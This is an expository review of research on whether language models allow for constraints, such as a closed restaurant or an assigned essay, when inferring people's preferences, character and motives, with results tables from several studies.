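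In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices. These predictions correlated more strongly with real human choices (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55).

People may make a similar mistake. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people expected others to follow average payoffs more closely than they did themselves. The gambles experiment has no human predictions to compare with the models', so it can't show whether the models' error is larger than people's.

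The inference depends on how reliably the observer expects people to take the better option. In Luce's rule, this reliability can be represented by a parameter β that multiplies every value. The earlier calculation used a β of 1 and gave a posterior of 0.73 after X was chosen over A. An observer who assumes a β of 3 gets 0.95, and one who assumes that people never slip is certain. If people's real β is 1, both observers are too confident. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans and colleagues, 2015) raises the same concern about software that learns what people value from their past choices, since people sometimes act on false beliefs.

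This error doesn't affect inferences from forced choices, because when X is the only option, the posterior is 0.50 for every β. A high β can even make an observer allow *more* for a constraint. Suppose A is still worth 1 but takes 2 units of effort to get, so that X is the better choice whether it is worth 0 or 2. The posterior after she takes X is 0.57 with a β of 1 but 0.51 with a β of 3, because the observer with the higher β is surer that someone who didn't like X would have taken it anyway. A model that overestimates people's rationality should therefore be overconfident about free choices and slightly too cautious about choices that the effort of getting the alternative already explains.

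How an observer interprets repeated choices can show whether they assume people choose perfectly. If people never made mistakes, a second identical choice would add no information. With a β of 1, which allows for mistakes, a second choice of X over A raises the posterior from 0.73 to 0.88. In another experiment by Jern and colleagues, 30 people compared choices made once with the same choices made several times and judged the repeated choices to be stronger evidence. People therefore don't expect others to choose perfectly. Liu and colleagues didn't give the models this test, so the evidence that models infer too much from a free choice is indirect and comes from the gambles.

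### Learning tastes from repeated choices

An assistant that books travel or recommends products sees many choices by the same person, and the options change each time. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation with simulated airline passengers. In each of five rounds, a language model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which flight the passenger took. Each of the 624 passengers has a different combination of strong, weak or absent preferences about these features, and always takes the flight that best fits them.

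For comparison, Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts with all 624 combinations equally probable and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. After the first and last rounds, they tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
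| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

The human participants advised only 48 of the passengers, so their scores aren't exactly comparable with the other scores. Most of the models learned little after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, did no better after 30 rounds, and chain of thought raised its score only to 39%. All these models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models trained to reason at length would do.

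Gemma's low score exaggerates how badly it inferred preferences, because it evidently also had trouble turning a known preference into a recommendation. When the researchers asked Gemma to rate the passenger's preferences and let a program choose the flight from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. Gemma's own recommendations barely improved when the researchers told it what the Bayesian Assistant had inferred.

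Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, a method they call Bayesian teaching. They used 6,240 five-round conversations in which the assistant recommended the program's best guesses, including the wrong ones. They trained other copies of the models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the passenger would take. Gemma reached 76% after Bayesian teaching and 61% after training on the correct answers. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also learned more from the guesses.

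Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even wrong ones, works better than training on correct answers because the guesses always follow from the choices seen so far. In the first round, nothing in the conversation indicates which flight the passenger will want, so a model trained on correct answers has to imitate knowledge it can't have. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%, so errors alone don't explain the benefit.

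The flight task is relevant to constraints because some sets of options reveal more about a person's preferences than others. Choosing between two flights that differ only in price reveals a definite preference about price, whereas a choice between flights that differ in every feature has many possible explanations. A good observer should therefore change its beliefs more after the first kind of choice. The original Gemma showed no sensitivity to this difference, while the trained versions did, especially the one that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant.

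The original Gemma model's result is weak evidence of constraint neglect, though. The model learned almost nothing from any choice, so there was little learning for the options to affect. Every round also offered three flights, so the experiment never tested what a model infers when a passenger has no alternative.

The training carried over to other products. Without further training, the Bayesian-taught Gemma scored 66% at recommending hotels, up from 37%, and 73% at recommending real products from an online shop, up from 54%. A copy trained directly on the shopping task reached 84%. These gains suggest the model learned something more general than facts about flights, such as how to keep revising its estimate of a customer's preferences.

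When 500 real people replaced the simulated passengers, the original models did well from the start but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to common tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights. Google Research's summary of the work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, also reports that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. A model that assumes this can make accurate recommendations for typical customers without inferring anything from their choices. Unusual tastes are therefore a better test of inference, and the original Gemma did worse the further a simulated passenger's preferences were from its initial assumptions.

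Real people also sometimes chose flights that didn't fit the preferences they had stated. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that passengers never make such mistakes, so one careless choice can make it rule out a person's true preferences. When Qiu and colleagues made simulated passengers choose a worse flight 10% to 60% of the time, the Bayesian-taught Gemma recommended flights more accurately than the Bayesian Assistant it had learned from.

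## Stories in which the preferred option is unavailable

Every option stayed available in the flight experiments. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, by Rebekah Gelpí, Eric Xue and William Cunningham of the University of Toronto, is the most direct test so far of whether a language model allows for an unavailable option. In its stories, the restaurant that a customer wants may turn out to be closed.

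### One walk with two meanings

The test is set in a food court with four rooms in a row. The second room leads to a Chinese restaurant, the third to a Mexican restaurant and the fourth to a Japanese restaurant. A customer called Bob starts in the first room, where he can see only the Chinese restaurant. The Mexican restaurant comes into view in the second room and the Japanese restaurant in the third. Restaurants are nearly always open, so Bob can expect each one to be open until he sees that it's closed.

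Bob walks past the Chinese restaurant into the third room. Then he turns round, goes back to the second room and eats Chinese food.

If the Japanese restaurant is closed, Bob's walk is enough to infer his full ranking of the three cuisines. He passed an open Chinese restaurant, so he wanted something further on. In the third room he saw that the Japanese restaurant was closed, and he went back for Chinese food even though the Mexican restaurant was right beside him. He evidently likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If the Japanese restaurant is open, the same walk makes little sense for anyone with firm tastes, because Bob could have eaten at any of the three but walked past the Chinese restaurant only to come back to it.

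To get the closed version right, an observer has to account for both the Japanese restaurant being closed and Bob not knowing this when he set out. If he had known, and Chinese food was his second choice, he would have gone straight to the Chinese restaurant. Walking past it is evidence that he prefers Japanese food, but only because he thought he could get some.

Gelpí and colleagues treat the open version as a sign of weak or inconsistent preferences. That is reasonable, but it is almost as plausible that Bob likes Chinese food best and made one needless trip. If a customer with a firm ranking always heads for the best restaurant that he doesn't know to be closed, then with the Japanese restaurant open, every possible ranking leaves at least one of Bob's moves unexplained. The rankings with Chinese first leave only one, the trip into the third room. An observer who concludes that Bob likes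 Chinese food best is therefore only somewhat hasty in the open version, but wrong in the closed one.

### What GPT-4o concluded

GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about Bob's tastes, and each started with a probability of 5%. One was that he prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican. Three others fit the open version: that Bob chooses at random, that he isn't picky and takes the convenient Chinese option, or that he decides between Chinese and Japanese based on his plans after lunch.

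The researchers then described Bob's walk to GPT-4o one step at a time. In each prompt, they stated which restaurants Bob could see, whether those restaurants were open, and that people can't eat at a closed restaurant even if they like the food. GPT-4o therefore didn't have to discover the constraint or work out that it mattered.

The researchers compared five ways of using the model, with ten runs of each version. In the first, the bare model simply gave its updated probabilities. The second used chain of thought. The third was ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the fourth was Reflexion, in which it criticises its own earlier attempts. The fifth was their own scaffold, LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning), which asks GPT-4o for predictions and combines them using Bayes' rule.

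| Method | Closed: probability of Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | Open: probability of the three weak-preference hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bob moves | 5% | 15% |
| Bare GPT-4o | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |

In the closed version, after observing Bob's walk, the bare GPT-4o model assigned a probability of 1.2% to the one ranking that explains it, down from 5% at the start. It assigned the same ranking 1.9% in the open version, so closing the restaurant lowered the probability by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. LAIP assigned that ranking 48.4% in the closed version and 0.3% in the open one.

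Chain of thought helped, but the correct ranking still got only 11.9%. Ordinary written reasoning may do even worse, because the paper's description of the methods suggests that this prompt spelled out LAIP's steps, which is much more help than a plain instruction to think step by step.

In both versions, ReAct and Reflexion grew more confident that Bob preferred Chinese food, which he finally ate. In the closed version, they seem to have overlooked the constraint. More reasoning evidently doesn't help if the model keeps returning to the outcome.

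The bare model's result is harder to classify because it gave the correct ranking almost no weight in either version. It may have ignored the closure or made poor use of the whole walk. The hypotheses also overlap, since a man who decides between Chinese and Japanese after checking his plans might also rank Japanese first. This means no exact value is correct for the first column, although the figure should plainly rise above 5%.

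### How LAIP works

LAIP divides the inference into smaller questions and uses the language model to answer most of them. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) had already combined a language model with inverse planning to make social inferences from written descriptions. LAIP's contribution is to have the model generate the hypotheses, and in open-ended stories the possible actions too, so a researcher doesn't have to list them in advance.

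LAIP first asks the model for hypotheses about the person and a prior probability for each, though the results above used equal priors. Before every move, it takes one hypothesis at a time and describes what the person can see and where they can go. It then asks the model to reason about what someone with those tastes would do next and to give each possible action a probability. These probabilities are the likelihoods, which a program rescales to add up to one.

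The program uses the person's actual action only after this step, when it updates the probability of each hypothesis with Bayes' rule. Each posterior then becomes the prior for the next move. With 20 hypotheses and four moves, the story about Bob's lunch requires about 80 separate predictions.

Take the moment when Bob stands in the third room. Suppose the model thinks that a man who ranks Japanese first and Chinese second would turn back with probability 0.9 if the Japanese restaurant were closed and 0.05 if it were open. For a man who ranks Mexican first, the probability is 0.05 either way. When Bob turns back in the closed version, the first hypothesis gains on the second by a factor of 18. In the open version it gains nothing. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation is LAIP's.)

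The order of the steps probably matters as much as the arithmetic. The model makes its predictions before it learns what Bob does, so the Chinese meal can't influence them. Each question also includes the constraint. A model asked what a lover of Japanese food would do at a closed Japanese restaurant can hardly overlook the closure, as it might if asked only what Bob likes.

In the closed version, LAIP's probabilities also changed most at the right moment, when Bob turned back after seeing the Japanese restaurant. Gelpí and colleagues measured the shift at each step with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The shift when Bob turned back was 0.47, and the next largest, when he walked past the Chinese restaurant, was 0.30.

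### Ten walks and an ideal observer

A second study used ten walks through the same food court and compared the models with a program that acted as an optimal observer. The program assumed that each restaurant was open with probability 0.95 until Bob could see it, and that he took the shortest path to his favourite, apart from a 1% chance of a random move. All the models now used the same fixed set of hypotheses.

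Several of the walks have the same moves but different closures, which changes how much can be inferred from the moves. Three restaurants can be ranked in six ways, and the table shows how many of those rankings account for every move.

| Bob's moves | Closed restaurants | Rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| To the second room, then Chinese | None | 2 |
| To the second room, then Chinese | Mexican | 3 |
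| To the third room, then Mexican | None | 2 |
| To the third room, then Mexican | Chinese | 3 |
| To the fourth room, for Japanese | None | 2 |
| To the fourth room, for Japanese | Mexican | 3 |
| To the fourth room, for Japanese | Chinese | 3 |
| To the fourth room, for Japanese | Chinese and Mexican | 6 |
| To the third room, then back | Japanese | 1 |
| To the third room, then back | None | 0 |

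When all three restaurants are open, Bob's walk to the Japanese one shows that he likes Japanese food best, but when the other two are closed, the same walk reveals nothing about his tastes, as in the empty coffee pot example. Comparing a model's answers to these two walks would be a clean test of constraint neglect, but Gelpí and colleagues report averages over many walks and give no separate results for these two.

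They tested seven models, with five runs of each walk. The table shows how closely the models' probabilities correlated with the optimal observer's over all ten walks. It includes full LAIP, a version in which the model applied Bayes' rule itself, and a version in which the model carried out every step in a single call.

| Model | Full LAIP | Model does the arithmetic | All steps in one call | Chain of thought | Bare model |
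|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o did no worse when it did its own arithmetic than when a program did it. Gemma 2 and GPT-3.5 achieved a fair match only with the program, so it mainly helps weaker models. Doing the whole task in one call was harder, but GPT-4o still scored 0.80, and only its smaller version came close.

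When told only to think step by step, GPT-4o reached just 0.26. It could evidently predict what people with different tastes would do, and it could do the calculations when told to, but it didn't approach the problem that way on its own. Models trained since then to reason at length may do so without being told, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the restaurant task with them.

These results also affect how to interpret the first study. In four of its ten walks, every restaurant was open, and the bare models' answers had no significant correlation with the optimal observer's overall. The models may well have been bad at interpreting walks in general. If so, their failure with the closed Japanese restaurant is weaker evidence about how they handle constraints than the contrast between 1.2% and 48.4% suggests.

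Gelpí and colleagues compared LAIP with an optimal observer model and collected no human answers. They infer that LAIP's answers are close to human intuition from a 2011 study by Baker and colleagues, in which a similar Bayesian model matched people's judgments about a walker choosing between food trucks. But if LAIP's answers and people's answers each correlated at 0.94 with the same optimal observer, their correlation with each other could still be as low as 0.77.

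### Alice's lunches

The third study is closer to everyday life than the food court, which has few possible moves and a prompt that reads like the rules of a board game. Carol has to book a restaurant for a surprise birthday party for her colleague Alice. She doesn't know what Alice likes to eat, but she often sees her at lunch.

Carol watches four meals. The first is at the food court in their building, which sells coffee, pizza, sushi, burgers, shawarma and sandwiches. The second is downtown, with a wide choice nearby and some Thai and Malaysian restaurants a little further away. The third is on a work trip to a very small town that has only American fast food, coffee and doughnuts. At the fourth, Alice can choose among restaurants serving food from around the world, but she is ill and needs something plain.

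Google's Gemma 2 played Alice, whose favourite foods included Thai and Indian. She followed her tastes at one of four meals, when she chose Thai food. Her other three choices reflected what was available, where she was or how she felt. GPT-4o played Carol, either alone or as part of LAIP, and assigned probabilities to 20 hypotheses about Alice. The table shows the most informative hypotheses.

| Hypothesis about Alice | Bare GPT-4o | LAIP |
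|---|---|---|
| Careful with money, wants cheap and filling meals | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| Prefers simple home cooking | 24.1% | 0.9% |
| Enjoys new and exotic cuisines | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| Loves comfort food | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| Loves Thai food | 2.3% | 18.9% |
| Loves Indian food | 0.2% | 18.5% |
| Loves Mexican food | 0.2% | 14.5% |

Gelpí and colleagues group the hypotheses about money, home cooking and comfort food as a taste for plain or comfort food, and report that GPT-4o alone gave them a combined probability of 62.2%. This looks like the most familiar form of constraint neglect. Alice ate fast food because the town had nothing else, and plain food because she was ill. Both reasons were explicit in the scenes, but GPT-4o treated the meals as expressions of taste.

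The total needs careful interpretation because GPT-4o assigned a quarter of its probability to Alice being careful with money. This mistake differs from thinking she likes plain food, although both explain meals she had no choice about by something about her. The other two hypotheses account for 37%.

The paper's text reports a combined probability for Thai and Indian food of 37.1% from LAIP and 4.7% from the bare model. The full list of probabilities in its appendix gives slightly different sums, 37.4% and 2.6%, but the gap is large either way.

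LAIP gets more credit than the evidence supports. It was right not to infer a love of burgers from the small-town lunch, but it seems to have inferred too little from the one meal Alice chose freely. She chose Thai food when she had plenty of alternatives and had to go further for it, so LAIP should have rated Thai well above Indian, which she never ate in front of Carol. Instead it rated the two almost equally, with Mexican food, which none of the scenes mentions, not far behind.

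Part of the reason may be the way LAIP matches meals to predictions. In this study, it asks the model to list six things Alice might do and to estimate how likely each is under every hypothesis. Alice then states her action in her own words, which may match none of the six. LAIP measures how similar her action is to each listed one by cosine similarity, then converts the six scores into weights with the same exponential formula as Luce's rule. If the right action scores 0.9 and the other five score 0.4, the formula, as the paper writes it, gives the right action a weight of only 25% and each of the wrong ones 15%.

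Such weights would weaken the evidence from every meal. An observer who learns slowly is also less easily misled by forced choices, so some of LAIP's caution about plain food may only reflect slow learning. This could be tested with a version in which Alice eats the same four meals while in good health and with Thai and Indian food close at hand. An observer that accounts for constraints should then move towards plain food, while one that merely learns slowly would hardly change its answer. The study has no such version, and it follows only one invented person through four lunches.

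### Stories with human answers

The restaurant studies lack human judgments, but *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) includes them for a different kind of story. In its experiments, 1,554 American adults read short stories. In one, two people at a food truck can either walk away, fetch a knife to divide a burrito, or take bites from the same burrito. The stories varied in how well the two people knew each other, how hard it was to get a knife, or how much they wanted the food.

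The researchers treat a formal relationship as a constraint, much like a wall or a long walk. Biting from the same burrito is awkward for two people who have just met and easy for a couple. Leaving out the weights on each term, the value of an action in their model is

U = desire × goal satisfaction − effort − risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Goal satisfaction is how well the action gets the pair what they want. Risk is how much it exposes them to each other, for example through saliva, and the exponent γ controls how quickly the discomfort fades as people become closer. For a fully intimate pair, the last term is zero.

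Readers adjusted for all of this. They took sharing as stronger evidence of wanting the food when the two people had a formal relationship, because the desire had to outweigh the awkwardness. They took declining to share as stronger evidence of not wanting it when the pair were close. Readers also made adjustments when asked how close two people were. They gave less weight to a shared burrito if a knife was hard to get or if the pair badly wanted the food, for instance because they were hungry and had no other options, since those facts already explained the sharing.

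Adults can therefore explain away in everyday stories, at least when the constraint is stated and they rate their beliefs both before and after the action. The model's predictions correlated with adults' average answers at about 0.99. A version of the model without the discomfort term still accounted for physical effort, but it gave almost the same answers for strangers as for couples.

The language model Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, read each story, usually proposed two to four other things the pair might have done, and rated every action for effort, risk and goal satisfaction. A separate program did the inference. Its predictions matched people's judgments so well that Llama was evidently good enough at suggesting alternatives and estimating their effort and risk. But Chen and colleagues only compared versions of the program that used Llama's suggestions, so the results don't show whether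 Llama would have reached the same conclusions unaided. Running their stories on language models alone, with and without the easy knife, would be a much better test than Alice's four lunches.

### What newer models do on related tasks

Tests of models from 2026 are related to this question but don't address it directly. Some measure whether a model can infer what people want, but don't vary what is available. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly answered 93% of questions about characters' beliefs but only 66% of those about their desires, and that OpenAI's o3 showed a similar gap. Desires are evidently still harder for models than beliefs, but the gap isn't specific to situations with constraints.

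In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) used a program to generate stories that models could not have seen in training. In updated results from 2026, which include GPT-5.4, every model did worst on questions about a character's goal, such as whom Bob is trying to follow from room to room. The stories about preferences take place in an art gallery, where a visitor asks how anyone could like a certain painting. These stories test whether a model can draw a conclusion from a remark, but none of them include a character who has to settle for a second choice.

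Other tests do state a constraint, but ask the model to choose an action rather than infer what someone wants. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) presents 500 everyday decisions between two options, each with a stated fact that settles the answer. Google's Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, OpenAI's GPT 8.8%, Anthropic's Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model 36.4%. On 42% of the questions, at least one of the four was wrong. The paper attributes such errors to a striking detail that draws the model towards a familiar association. Inferring "he likes Chinese food" from "he ate Chinese food" could be the same kind of error. If so, the best recent models should make it less often than GPT-4o did.

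Models can also apply a preference when circumstances make it impractical. *PairPref* (2026) tells a model what a user likes and then describes two situations, one in which the preference should guide the answer and one in which it shouldn't. One user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In the second situation, the only coffee is in an urn, and the model advises skipping it and visiting another shop later. Eight models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs. They gave the user's tastes too much weight and the circumstances too little, but this isn't constraint neglect in the sense of the restaurant studies, because the prompt stated the user's tastes and the models had nothing to infer.

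The same difficulty affects assistants that remember their users between conversations. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *HabitusMem* that most memory systems store what a user said or did without recording how far it applies, so a gift bought for a friend looks like evidence of the user's own taste. They train a small language model to record each belief about the user with its evidence, status and scope. The model can mark an order of oat milk as applying to one delivery only, so that an assistant planning dinner later will ignore it.

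HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems that Lu and colleagues tested on two benchmarks of personalised assistance. It doesn't calculate likelihoods, and it depends on the history to show that a choice was unusual, which shopping records often don't do. If a customer buys a different brand because the usual one is out of stock, and the log lists only the purchase, the assistant can't tell the substitute from a new favourite.

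## Questionnaires about motive, character and blame

The restaurant and food-truck stories test inferences about what someone likes. Social psychologists have more often studied how people judge someone's character, beliefs or motives, such as whether a writer believes the views in their essay or why an employee reported a fraud. They usually present a short story followed by rating scales. Researchers have given many such questionnaires to language models because the format is easy to run on dozens of models at once. The results are harder to interpret than those of the restaurant test, and the human findings behind the questionnaires are disputed.

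### The essay experiment and its critics

Jones and Harris told students that an instructor had assigned the side of a pro-Castro essay, but the students still thought the writer favoured Castro. Jones and Harris considered this irrational because the assignment was enough to explain the essay. Many later experiments found the same effect, which psychologists call the correspondence bias. Lee Ross gave the best-known explanation in 1977, calling it the fundamental attribution error. He argued that people have a faulty theory of behaviour that gives too much weight to character and too little to circumstances.

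In *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, Drew Walker, Kevin Smith and Edward Vul argue that the students who inferred a writer's beliefs from an assigned essay may have reasoned well. No light bulb works during a power cut, so a dark bulb is no evidence that the bulb is broken. An instructor's orders constrain students less completely. When Sherman told university students in 1980 to write in support of a controversial policy, fewer than 70% complied. If opponents of a policy refuse more often than its supporters do, an assigned essay is still some evidence of what its writer believes.

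Walker and his co-authors express this with a formula:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

Here, a is the probability that a person takes the action, s is the push from the situation and d is the push from the person's disposition. If s or d is 0, it pushes in neither direction. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical class in which half the students support Castro (d = 2) and half oppose him (d = −2).

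| Push from the instructor (s) | Chance a supporter writes a pro-Castro essay | Chance an opponent does | Share of the class that writes one | Posterior that the writer is a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, free choice | 0.88 | 0.12 | 50% | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 67% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 94% | 0.53 |

The middle row is consistent with the compliance Sherman found. In that row, a reader should be 72% confident that the writer supports Castro. An answer of 88% would show constraint neglect, but 50% would also be wrong, because it assumes that every writer would follow the instruction.

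Michael Morris and Richard Larrick tested a simpler version of this argument in 1995. They repeated the Castro study and also asked participants how likely supporters and opponents were to write such an essay. The participants' judgments of the writer were consistent with their own estimates. The remaining question is whether those estimates are accurate. Someone who underestimates how readily opponents obey will be too confident that the writer supports Castro, even if their reasoning is correct. Gilbert and Malone list unrealistic expectations of behaviour among the causes of the bias.

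The formula also accounts for a finding that Ross's explanation doesn't predict. In 1982, George Quattrone found that people who know someone's disposition and have to judge the situation tend to overestimate the situation's influence. Since s and d enter the formula in the same way, the same reasoning applies to both cases.

This defence works only for constraints that people can resist. It wouldn't excuse an observer who infers that someone loves burgers because they ate one for lunch in a town where burgers are the only food available.

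### Casting the model as actor or observer

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which covered 30 biases and 20 models, included an early test of the fundamental attribution error in language models. Each test for this bias describes a controversial action by a manager and offers explanations based on character and on circumstances. One version of the prompt casts the model as the person who acted, and the other casts it as an observer. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model explains its own action by circumstances and the other person's by character.

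The 20 models averaged 0.10, and GPT-4o scored 0.18. Random answers scored 0.03, so the effect was small. All these models are now old.

More importantly, the two versions change the model's role but not the circumstances. A model that explained every action by character, however strong the pressure on the person, would score 0, the same as a perfect observer. Malberg and colleagues based the test partly on a human study by Flick and Schweitzer, *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021), which varied both role and circumstances. In it, 360 people read about a car accident in favourable or unfavourable conditions, with either themselves or a stranger driving. The conditions affected how much they blamed the situation only when they imagined themselves driving. The version for language models doesn't vary the circumstances, which is the part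 of the design that concerns constraints.

In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test of the same kind on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. They generated 200 records of failures with no clear cause, such as a request that could have timed out because of a slow server or bad settings. Each model read every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as a reviewer, and had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

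In the 100 records of two agents working together, GPT-5.1 blamed the circumstances when it was the actor but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer 23 times. It did the reverse only three times, so random inconsistency can't account for most of the difference. In the 100 records of an agent working for a human, the figures were five and one. This isn't clear evidence of improvement, because GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in the other 94 records.

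Small asymmetries can also come from caution. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), 800 simulated players run by Llama 3.3 70B and 764 human participants divided credit and blame between themselves and a partner. The simulated players favoured themselves less than the people did, but they chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials.

A second test by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing for constraint neglect, because the cause of each failure can be checked. A program retrieves documents, and an agent answers a question from them. The agent could not have answered properly if the necessary document is missing, but if the document is there and the answer is wrong, the agent's reasoning is at fault. A model has to classify each case as missing evidence, faulty reasoning or a correct answer.

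Three open-weight models (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.6) classified 44% to 53% of cases correctly when the questions were about finance, and 34% to 48% when they were about databases. A much smaller model that Li and colleagues trained to argue both sides before deciding scored 71% on finance and 61% on databases. These scores show that the three models were bad at telling an impossible task from a badly done one, but not whether they erred more often by blaming the agent. A model might also fail because it can't tell which document a financial question requires, which would be a failure to notice the constraint.

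### Ratings with no right answer

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gave 45 models a questionnaire on eight biases. One is "overattribution", the paper's term for explaining too much of people's behavior by their character. In one example, a highly qualified job candidate seems irritable and disengaged. The model can ask whether something is wrong or conclude that the candidate is a poor fit, and the second answer counts as biased. The score is the share of unbiased answers.

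GPT-4.1 scored 0.89, Llama 3.3 70B 0.84, o4-mini 0.66 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.54. More detailed prompts reduced most of the other biases but made this one worse. The average score fell from 0.67 with the least detailed prompts to between 0.52 and 0.59 with more detailed ones. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the behaviour that invites the biased answer.

It is hard to say how many of the "biased" answers were mistakes, because irritability in an interview is at least weak evidence about a candidate. Asking what is wrong is also considerate whatever the interviewer believes, so a model that always chose the polite option would get a perfect score. A test of constraint neglect would need a second version in which, for example, the candidate has just come off a delayed overnight flight, but the questionnaire has no such pairs.

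Another study covers explanations for success and failure. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, wrote 140,000 prompts about people who succeed or fail at things such as a maths competition or a programming class. The model chooses among four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The main measure is

d = (P(effort) + P(ability)) − (P(difficulty) + P(luck))

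where each P is the probability the model gives to that explanation. A positive d means that the model leans towards causes inside the person.

Aya Expanse 8B, the smallest of the three main models, favoured difficulty and luck as explanations for both success and failure, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B favoured internal causes. Raj and colleagues, who also compared three sizes of Llama, conclude that larger models favour internal causes more. This isn't clear evidence that larger models neglect circumstances more, because the prompts don't say how hard the exam was or who else entered the competition. Winning a national competition usually takes ability, so the larger models' answers may simply reflect more knowledge of competitions.

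The prompts also vary the person's name, gender, nationality, race and religion. This comparison is more informative because only the identity changes, not the event. Models explained the outcomes of Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women by internal causes more often than those of men from the same groups. They also often attributed failures by Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to internal causes. Raj and colleagues summarise the pattern as less credit and more blame for marginalised groups, but some of the details don't fit. For instance, models mostly gave external explanations for both White and Black men.

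These differences suggest that a model's assumptions about a group affect how it explains a member's actions. They don't show whether those assumptions also make it overlook constraints. Children neglect constraints more when a choice fits a stereotype, and adding an easy and a hard version of each exam to these prompts would show whether models do the same.

Judging blame also requires asking what would have happened otherwise. A worker who contributed little because nobody could have done more deserves a different judgment from one who held back. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) compared three models' judgments about a collaborative task with seven theories of how people assign responsibility. The models based their judgments on what each person had actually contributed. An observer who judges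 only by what happened can easily overlook a constraint, although this task doesn't test that directly.

### Why a doctor reports a colleague

Two papers from late 2026 examine which motives models attribute to a person's action. Both use a story from a German study of whistleblowing. In it, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. He either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper. Readers rate 12 statements about his motives on a six-point scale. The statements cover duty, helping others, self-interest and a wish to harm.

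*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. Each model answered as 200 simulated people for each version of the story. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, with the smaller human group for comparison.

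| Rating | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

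The models agreed with people that reporting the fraud reflects well on the doctor, but they judged his motives differently, which a comparison of moral verdicts alone would have missed. People thought a doctor who reported was no keener to help others than one who kept quiet, and somewhat keener to do harm. Every model thought the doctor who reported was keener to help. Averaged over the whole study, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and the wish to harm 1.07 points lower. In four of the five models, seeing a wish to harm was also less strongly linked to a bad opinion of the doctor's character than it was in people.

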